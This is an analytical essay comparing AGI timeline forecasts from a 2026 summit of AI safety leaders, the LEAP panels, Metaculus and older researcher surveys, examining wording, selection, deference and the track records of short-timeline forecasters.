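| | Summit, February 2026 | LEAP, April to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | All work, including physical | Non-physical work |
| Occupations | More than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | Every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Tasks in each occupation | All of them | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical ones |
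| Human standard | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile |
| Cost | Lower than a human's | Up to five times a human's |
| When it counts | When it is feasible | When it is on sale and most panelists agree that it exists |

LEAP's definition sets a higher standard of quality, since the AI has to outperform the top tenth of lawyers or accountants instead of ordinary ones. It also allows no exceptions, so falling short in even one desk job would delay AGI, whereas the summit's definition allows AI to fall short in almost a tenth of roles.

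The summit's definition still looks harder to meet. It requires most roles to be completely automated at less than human cost, and because far more than a tenth of roles involve physical work, it also requires cheap and capable robots. The leaders gave a date 17 years earlier for what was probably the harder target. However, someone who expects good robots soon after good software, and thinks the last few desk jobs will be harder to automate, could reasonably consider the summit's definition easier to meet.

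A footnote in the institute's post on the results describes AGI as a commercial system that exceeds the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in the world at a task is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. If panelists had the footnote's definition in mind, that would explain some of the delay.

### What the 2050 median leaves out

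The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then gave dates, assuming this would happen. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The summit's respondents had no such assumption to make, so a fair comparison has to put the other 20% back in:

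P(AGI by year *t*) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year *t*, if it comes before 2100)

This gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between these points gives the following dates.

| | Summit leaders | LEAP experts, assuming AGI before 2100 | LEAP experts, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance | 2030 | 2039 | about 2042 |
| 50% chance | 2033 | 2050 | about 2057 |

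The last column is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers, which may come from different people. But it suggests that the experts' true even-odds date is in the late 2050s, and that the gap between them and the leaders is closer to 24 years than 17.

The question is also about when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is built. Experts already disagree about what current systems can do, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 might well add a few years for skeptics to be persuaded. Nobody knows how much of the delay this explains.

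The institute's post gives no AGI date for the public, but it gives all three groups' forecasts for a narrower milestone, AI that completes software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts therefore expect AGI about 20 years after this milestone. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who start from the same measure, expect a far shorter gap.

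In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and that when they didn't, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. By the eighth wave, the superforecasters forecast earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and the programming milestone.

### Disagreement is only half of the uncertainty

The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical LEAP expert is, so it can't be compared directly with the summit's range, which measures only disagreement. On many questions LEAP measures both kinds of spread, because each panelist gives a central forecast and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below.

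The institute fits a distribution to each person's answers, pools the distributions and splits the variance of the result:

total variance = average variance within individuals + variance between individuals' means

Across the relevant questions in the first three waves, 49% of the total uncertainty came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. For example, when forecasting the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the middle half of the experts gave central forecasts from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own middle range was nearly as wide, from 9% to 28%. The middle half of the pooled distribution was wider than either, from 7.3% to 34.6%.

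A survey that collected only central forecasts would have missed the 49% of the variance that comes from individual uncertainty. The full standard deviation is about 1.4 times what disagreement alone would give (√(1/0.51)). The leaders agreed with each other unusually closely, so individual uncertainty probably makes up more than half of their total variance, and the published range omits a larger share of it.

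The experts' professions explain very little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, so the tests may have missed real differences, but there is no sign that economists are more sceptical than company staff, as people often assume. A different mix of professions probably wouldn't have changed the panel's forecasts much.

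### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

Before the eighth wave, the LEAP result most directly relevant to short timelines came from three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that does about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it does nearly all freelance programming jobs that would take a person up to five days, and it can drive a car anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best human minds, writes prize-winning novels and does years of research in months or less.

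The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, so the figures were predicted shares of votes rather than probabilities. EA Forum user Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and titotal worked through why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

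Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a probability *p*, that a share *a* of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that a share *b* will choose it even if it doesn't. The share the expert should expect is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

With *p* = 23%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, the result is 36%. If the expert's answer is 23%, the same *a* and *b* imply that they give rapid progress only a 4% chance. If *b* is 5% instead, the implied chance is 21%. The published figure is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI.

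The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Under squared error, which titotal says the institute uses, the best answer is the expected share, 36%. Under absolute error, it would be the likelier of the two outcomes, 20%. Few panelists probably worked this out after reading more than three pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many people gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. If so, the original report was accidentally close to the truth for those people, but nobody can tell how many there were.

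The institute corrected its paper, and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, now also describes the figures as predicted shares of the panel. Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, discussed the criticism with titotal and defended the format. They argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute would have no agreed answer to a direct question and couldn't reward accuracy, whereas a panel vote provides an answer. Karger also thought it useful to ask experts to predict their peers' answers, because a stubborn individual can't distort the results as easily, and pointed out that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the whole paper, but would have asked for the experts' own probabilities as well. That seems clearly right, since one extra question would have avoided the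 problem.

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other objection, that panelists had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario. That scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher and make coffee in some modern homes, and Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000. Calling such a world "slow" may also have made panelists think of it as the minimum. One of the paper's authors replied that panelists were choosing the *best* match, so they could still pick "slow" if they expected less progress than it describes. The same author reported that some panelists had complained of the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

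Later events support the second complaint, at least for intellectual work. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Bouchard's point about the lack of a lower option is still a valid criticism of the survey's design.

The eighth wave's AGI question is a better guide to timelines because it asks for a probability and a date. It still refers to what the panel will say, so some of the ambiguity remains.

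### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2023

LEAP grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts between June and October 2022 and tried to persuade each other. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

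| Median chance that Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

At most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered, and only five of the experts specialised in the subject. Forecasting ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much superforecasters' estimates have risen. LEAP's superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. That is roughly double what the tournament's superforecasters gave for 2050. Some of the increase may come from the change of question, since one question depended on Bostrom's opinion and the other on a panel's vote.

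Other skilled forecasters already had much shorter timelines. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small team with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, gave AGI more than a one-in-four chance by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had said 1% a few months earlier. ChatGPT had come out in between and the definitions differed, but neither seems enough to explain such a large gap. Samotsvety's members had also spent more time on AI, and they included Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project. Forecasters with good records evidently can disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, so the results depend on which of them are asked.

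### Metaculus and the people who choose a question

Metaculus lets anyone register and forecast, and its question about the date of general AI is probably the most quoted of all timeline forecasts. For the question to resolve, somebody must announce a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it apart from a person, using text, images and sound
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions
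- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad set of exam questions, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt

The criteria don't mention jobs or costs. A system could meet all four and still be unable to cut hair or run a building site, so this should be an easier target than the summit's. The model car does require some robotics, which LEAP's definition leaves out. The criteria could also be met late merely because a company with a suitable system doesn't bother to build the car.

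The median was 2045 in April 2022 and had fallen to about 2031 by the end of 2024. The second figure is now two years old and may be out of date, since users can revise their forecasts at any time. The direction of the change was typical, as *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists, compared five kinds of expert forecast and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It also found that none of them seemed especially reliable.

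Metaculus has no sampling frame. LEAP chooses its experts and expects them to answer all or nearly all of the questions in a wave, including those that don't interest them. Metaculus users pick their own questions, and people who think AI will soon transform the world have more reason to pick this one. Suppose that a fifth of the site's users follow AI closely, and that 10% of them forecast on the question, compared with 1% of everybody else. The share of forecasts that come from close followers of AI is then

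(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 71%

The users aren't perfectly representative of informed people, and even if they were, the forecast would mostly reflect one fifth of them. The tournament had a milder version of this problem, since most of its participants didn't answer the Bostrom question.

In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard described Metaculus as heavily used by effective altruists and LessWrong readers. That is one person's impression, but if it's right, the site's median partly reflects the views of the same people who voted on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and its agreement with those votes shouldn't count as independent support. Users can also see the current median before forecasting, so newcomers may stay close to it.

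Metaculus scores forecasts, which gives its regular users a reason to be careful, but that incentive is weak for a question that may stay open for many years. By March 2026 the question had attracted 650 comments, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki. Greater participation makes the median steadier, but not more representative if newcomers join for the same reasons as earlier participants.

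## Why the groups give different dates

The summit's leaders gave a median of 2033 for human-level AI, and within three months the experts on the LEAP panel gave 2050. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, two readers debated why the leaders agreed with each other so much more than AI researchers had. One credited differing definitions, since the organisers had asked about 90% of jobs and AI Impacts had asked about all of them. The other thought the main reason was that the surveys reached different people, and that the two and a quarter years between them mattered much less. Any of these factors could also explain the gap in dates.

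For comparison, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* gives the views of 111 national-security practitioners, many of them current or former American officials. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports dates from the institute's 2022 tournament for superforecasters and experts. Participants forecast when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. The last column of the table is the median year minus the year the question was asked.

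| Group | When asked | What the AI must do | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit leaders | February 2026 | More than 90% of 2025 job roles | 2033 | 7 |
| National-security practitioners | April–July 2026 | "AGI" | 2032 | 6 |
| EA Forum voters | Late 2025 | Intellectual tasks that human experts do | 2035 | 10 |
| LessWrong users | December 2023 | Intellectual tasks that human experts do | 2030 | 7 |
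| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | Four tests, including building a model car | about 2033 | 7 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every desk job (assuming AGI before 2100) | 2050 | 24 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 2047 | 21 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | 93 |
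| Tournament experts | October 2022 | Four tests, including the Atari game | 2046 | 24 |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Same as tournament experts | 2060 | 38 |

### Wording and format

Wording and timing cannot explain a difference between two groups that answered the same question at the same time. The table has two such pairs. In the tournament, the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts', and in LEAP it was three years earlier. Both gaps are much smaller than the 69-year gap that a change of wording produced among AI researchers.

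The EA Forum and LessWrong polls also used the same question, but their medians are five years apart. LessWrong's users answered two years before the EA Forum's voters and still gave the earlier date, so a general drift towards earlier dates can't explain the gap. The EA Forum's slider may explain part of it.

The leaders' question most resembles the two that AI Impacts asked researchers. The researchers who also answered in years gave 2043 for every task and 2093 for every occupation, which are 10 and 60 years later than the leaders' date. We have no answer from researchers for 90% of jobs, so we can't say which gap is closer to the true one.

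The name of an event can change people's forecasts. After the tournament, its organisers asked 23 AI specialists for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, which they defined as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous record. The median was 15%. In the same questionnaire, they asked for the probability of growth that fast by 2100, without mentioning AI, and the specialists' median was 5%. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because its deadline is 30 years later. The superforecasters made the same mistake by a smaller margin, giving 3.8% and 3%. Apparently, people who work on AI think "transformative AI" is much more likely than the economic growth that defines it.

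Careful readers also interpret the same question differently. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although AI Impacts had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. If professional reviewers read the question that way, many respondents probably did too.

Wording alone could therefore explain the whole gap between the leaders and the researchers. It explains the LEAP gap less convincingly, because the leaders' definition includes physical work and looks harder to meet overall. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training in the same organisation often still disagree when looking at the same data.

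### The date of asking

Timing explains almost none of the gap between the leaders and the LEAP experts. The experts answered two to three months after the leaders. The AI Futures Project's forecasters were moving their dates earlier that spring, so the delay should, if anything, have narrowed the gap.

Timing could explain much more of the gap between the leaders and AI researchers, whose answers are 28 months older. From 2016 to 2023, the researchers' date for HLMI moved two years earlier per year. At that rate, a date of 2043 would have become about 2038 by February 2026, only five years after the leaders' date. But nearly all of the change happened in the final year. If the date hasn't changed since then, timing explains none of the gap. If it kept moving as fast as it did that year, the researchers would now expect human-level AI sooner than the leaders do.

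Metaculus's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Some of that shift may reflect a change in who was forecasting rather than people changing their minds. LEAP follows the same people over time, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of returning panelists raised their rating of AI's likely impact by more than one level over nine months, while 11% lowered it by more than one.

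Superforecasters were much more sceptical than experts in 2022 but slightly less sceptical than experts in 2026. Although the two projects used different questions and panels, superforecasters' greater caution in 2022 doesn't seem to be a permanent trait.

Oddly, three expert groups, answering in 2022, 2023 and 2026, all put human-level AI 24 years away. This could be the moving horizon that Sarma and colleagues describe, in which case the experts' dates will never match the leaders'. But the three definitions of human-level AI differ, and in 2016 AI researchers put it 45 years away.

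### Who joins the field

People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it, so they are more likely to join the field. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. It has 3,000 people in three equal groups, and everyone within a group has the same median year.

| Median year | People | Share who join | Number who join | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
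| 2032 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 71% |
| 2042 | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 21% |
| 2060 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 7% |

The median of all 3,000 people is 2042. Among the 140 who join, it is 2032, because

100 / (100 + 30 + 10) ≈ 71%

of them come from the group with the earliest date. The median has fallen by ten years although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything about AI.

Selection also makes people appear to agree more than they do. The middle half of the 3,000 dates runs from 2032 to 2060, but the middle half of the 140 runs only from 2032 to 2042. Suppose 10% of the earliest group's members, 5% of the middle group's and 2% of the latest group's attend a summit for the field. About 85% of the guests would have a median forecast of 2032, so the interquartile range would be zero.

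The effect depends on large differences in joining rates. If the groups joined at 10%, 7% and 4%, the group with the earliest forecasts would make up 48% of the field and the median would still be 2042. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the number of years selection has taken off the leaders' median is unknown.

Who attended the summit may have made its median forecast somewhat shorter. In a comment on the results, titotal pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists. They are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. But giving less weight to panelists with ties to effective altruism hardly changed LEAP's early forecasts, which is some evidence against a large effect.

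Most of the national-security practitioners presumably have no connection with longtermism, yet their median is 2032. They also thought there was a 90% chance of AGI by 2040, which makes them far more certain than Kokotajlo or Lifland. So a group can arrive at an early date without being longtermist. But 93% of the practitioners had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Institute for Security and Technology ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. People who agreed to answer 70 questions on the subject may well have taken AI more seriously than their colleagues. The project's summary also doesn't define AGI, and a "best guess" could be a mode rather than a median.

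### Four groups and one question

An older survey gives a cleaner estimate of how much the choice of group can matter. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups the same question between November 2012 and May 2013: by what year did they see a 50% chance of AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human"?

| Group | Answers | Median |
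|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

Participants at the AGI conferences gave a date eight to ten years earlier than the other groups did. Participants at the philosophy conference gave nearly the same date as the technical researchers, despite the conference's reputation for scepticism.

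Wording can't explain these differences, and timing hardly can. The survey can't show why the AGI group stood apart. Its members had chosen a branch of research that assumes general AI is worth attempting now. They had probably thought about the question more than most, and they had been listening to each other at a conference about ten days before the poll. They certainly shared some ideas that outsiders didn't. For example, 46% of them thought that whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) would be among the main contributors to human-level AI, compared with none of the most-cited authors.

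The 2013 gap was also proportionally smaller. The AGI group expected to wait 28 years, about three quarters of the 37 years the most-cited authors expected. The leaders' seven years are less than a third of the LEAP experts' 24. Either the groups have moved further apart since 2013 or the difference in questions is adding to the gap.

The survey also shows how the mix of respondents affects a headline figure. Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, and that group supplied 42% of the answers. Its members knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted the conferences, and 65% of them responded, compared with 10% of the Greek association.

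Some sceptics refused on principle to answer the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, called it biased and a waste of time. To see whether many others felt the same way, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails pressing 28 people who hadn't replied. Three answered, including two most-cited authors who expected human-level AI sooner than their group's median. This doesn't support the worry that the survey missed sceptics, but settling the question would require answers from the other 25.

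### Borrowed dates

The leaders' dates may also be early, and close together, because many leaders rely on the same few forecasters. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, raised the suspicion that everyone was treating everyone else's timeline as independent evidence when all of it came from perhaps ten people. If so, the community would be too confident, and people who often talk to each other would converge on similar dates without good reason.

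A commenter on the post described a similar case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain milestone, citing smart people they trusted. The commenter spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others, and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. A forecast repeated secondhand can therefore be right, but a dozen people repeating it provide no more evidence than Hassabis did alone.

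Simple arithmetic shows what borrowing does to a survey. Suppose that each person's answer is a weighted average of a famous forecast and their own estimate:

answer = *w* × famous forecast + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

Say the famous forecast is 2029, the median of people's own estimates is 2045, and the middle half of those estimates spans 20 years. If everyone gives the famous forecast a weight of 75%, the group median is

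0.75 × 2029 + 0.25 × 2045 = 2033

and the middle half of the answers spans only five years. I chose these numbers to reproduce the summit's median and interquartile range, so they are no evidence that its respondents did this. They do show that a narrow spread is compatible with a lot of private disagreement.

Borrowing also reduces the number of independent opinions. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* answers is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

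*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the opinions of 59 respondents have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, they are equivalent to about nine independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about three. Surveying more people would not remove a shared error, such as a flaw in a model they have all read.

There is anecdotal evidence of this among longtermists. A reader of the summit's results asked one commenter to forecast the time between weak AGI and superintelligence. The commenter didn't want to work through the definitions and replied that the AI Futures Model was "pretty similar" to their own views. On LessWrong, another forecaster responded to the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026 by placing their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at the numbers more carefully, the forecaster withdrew this, moved to slightly longer timelines and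 admitted that their views weren't very stable. Both people had clearly thought about the subject, and agreeing with a model isn't the same as copying it, but both used the two best-known forecasters as reference points.

Other groups borrow forecasts too. In the 2022 tournament, one team wrote that it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had thought a lot about the question, and named the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus. It also cited AI Impacts' survey of researchers. The groups in the table are therefore not fully independent, and when several of them move in the same direction, it is probably partly because one group has read another's results.

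The published results don't show how the summit's respondents arrived at their dates, so the effect of selection can't be quantified. Strong selection would produce a narrow spread of dates, but so would 59 people independently reaching the same well-founded conclusion.

### Do early dates come from closer study?

Longtermists can reasonably reply that they may expect AI sooner because they have studied the question more closely than other people, in which case their dates deserve more weight. This argument is fairly strong when they are compared with AI researchers in general, since about nine in ten of the researchers surveyed had no particular interest in the subject and their answers to similar questions were decades apart. The Samotsvety forecasters, who had spent more time on AI than most superforecasters, also support the argument. According to Hadshar, in January 2023 they gave AGI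 a 63% chance by 2050, about three times what the tournament's superforecasters had given using a different definition.

Other evidence fits less well. The tournament's nine AI specialists gave a median of 2046, the same as its experts overall. Ege Erdil helped build a detailed economic model of AI automation, so he is unlikely to have neglected the question, yet his median is 2040.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether experts who know more about AI safety hold different beliefs from those who know less. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

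| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety ideas. Among all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

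We would expect this if studying AI safety convinces people that AGI is near, but also if people who already think AGI is near go on to study AI safety. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. Field also didn't collect forecasts. The question about timelines was when people *should* build AGI, and someone can think AGI is too far away to worry about without having a year in mind.

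The sample of safety researchers was also tiny. It probably had just seven people, since their average score on each of Field's nine statements is a multiple of 1/7 (1.86, for instance, is 13/7 rounded). Most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field, so it is hard to tell the effects of study from those of a shared environment.

People can also know a lot about AI safety without knowing when AGI will come. Instrumental convergence, for example, concerns what an advanced AI would do, and a person could understand it well and have no idea whether such an AI is five or fifty years away. The safety researchers in Field's survey were less familiar than the other respondents with some of the harder machine-learning concepts.

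Time spent studying timelines helps only if people hear both sides. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warned that technical arguments for a date are usually heavily filtered before anyone hears them, and wondered whether their proponents would mention the counterarguments. Another described "anti-deference", where people in AI safety dismiss a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus so completely that his doubts make them expect AGI even sooner. Under these conditions, someone could read about timelines for years and become more confident without becoming much better informed.

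I think closer study probably explains part of the gap between the leaders and AI researchers, but much less of the gap between the leaders and LEAP. LEAP's superforecasters also spent a lot of time on their answers, yet their median for AGI is 14 years later than the leaders'.

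## Whether the shorter forecasts have been more accurate

The 2033 median could be right even if the summit's guests were unrepresentative, because how the organisers chose them has no bearing on when AI will be able to do 90% of jobs. If some people joined the field because they saw where AI was heading before others did, their forecasts deserve more weight, even though that same foresight makes them unusual.

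Nobody can score the dates themselves yet. Even a missed early date is weak evidence, because a careful forecaster never gives it a very high probability. At least one summit respondent saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. Suppose the year ends without it, and compare this person with a sceptic who put the chance at 1%. They gave 75% and 99% to what actually happened, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the respondent a little less:

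0.75 / (0.75 + 0.99) ≈ 43%

Near-term forecasts, such as those of test scores and company revenue, can be checked much sooner. The summit's organisers didn't ask the leaders for any, so the leaders have no track record of their own. The best available evidence is the record of people with similar views.

### A survey of people with short timelines

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI, surveyed 421 people on how AI would progress that year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results in 2026 with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their timelines were somewhat shorter than the summit leaders',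 even though their definition of HLMI was more demanding.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
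| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the FrontierMath one was partly lucky because two errors largely cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

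Revenue was nearly double the forecast. The survey had shown respondents an outdated figure for OpenAI, and the actual starting total was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents were also overconfident on this question. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the true revenue, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks.

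Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but these results show no special foresight about risks.

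Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group had made more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). Most of the second group still expected HLMI in the 2030s, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who expect it in 2050.

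### A panel with later dates

The LEAP panel, whose experts gave 2050 as their forecast for AGI, is a better comparison. In October 2026 Todd compared its forecasts, among others, with what had happened, and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is a longtermist assessing his own side's record, using forecasts he chose. He does list his own wrong forecasts, and other sources support several of his figures.

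As a LEAP panelist in August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, in line with Epoch AI's figure, and it reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, a year earlier than the panel's date, and they answered months before the panel did. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between the two groups, and the people with short timelines were clearly more accurate. The starting figure they saw may have helped them, since it came from OpenAI's own testing and was higher than Epoch AI's measurement of the same model.

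LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, shows a similar gap. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, and AI scored 53% a year before then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters in the panel's fourth wave expected at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030. If the 53% Todd reports refers to the same problems, AI was close to that level about four years early.

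Todd is a little harsh on the panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. He writes that most panelists expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached that in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median but just short of the other two.

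The panel's forecast still looks slow. The experts expected

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings

in just over eight months, and about one of these had happened before the survey closed. Mythos may have been an unusually large jump, since the AI Futures Project judged it to be above Anthropic's long-term trend. But in October Todd thought that his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track. This measure may not settle many more arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

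The panel underestimated some real-world figures too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

One forecast about ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting events, seems to have been about right. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that AI had matched superforecasters in 2026 but had not clearly surpassed them.

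Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he misread how scores grow. When a benchmark is new, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so forecasters can guess too low if they expect the next rise to be another two points. He had also placed his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, but the faster trend continued.

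Forecasters had made the panel's mistake before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from its 2022 tournament and found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute also found that superforecasters and experts were equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament. So the superforecasters still had their general skill, but their usual caution worked badly on AI.

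Older evidence is more mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the milestones that AI researchers had forecast in 2016 and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Since then, AI revenue has grown faster than almost everyone expected.

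### *AI 2027* at three-quarters speed

*AI 2027* gives dates for the developments it predicts, so its pace can be compared with actual progress. If AI moves at 75% of the scenario's pace, a development it placed 12 months after publication takes 16 months. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

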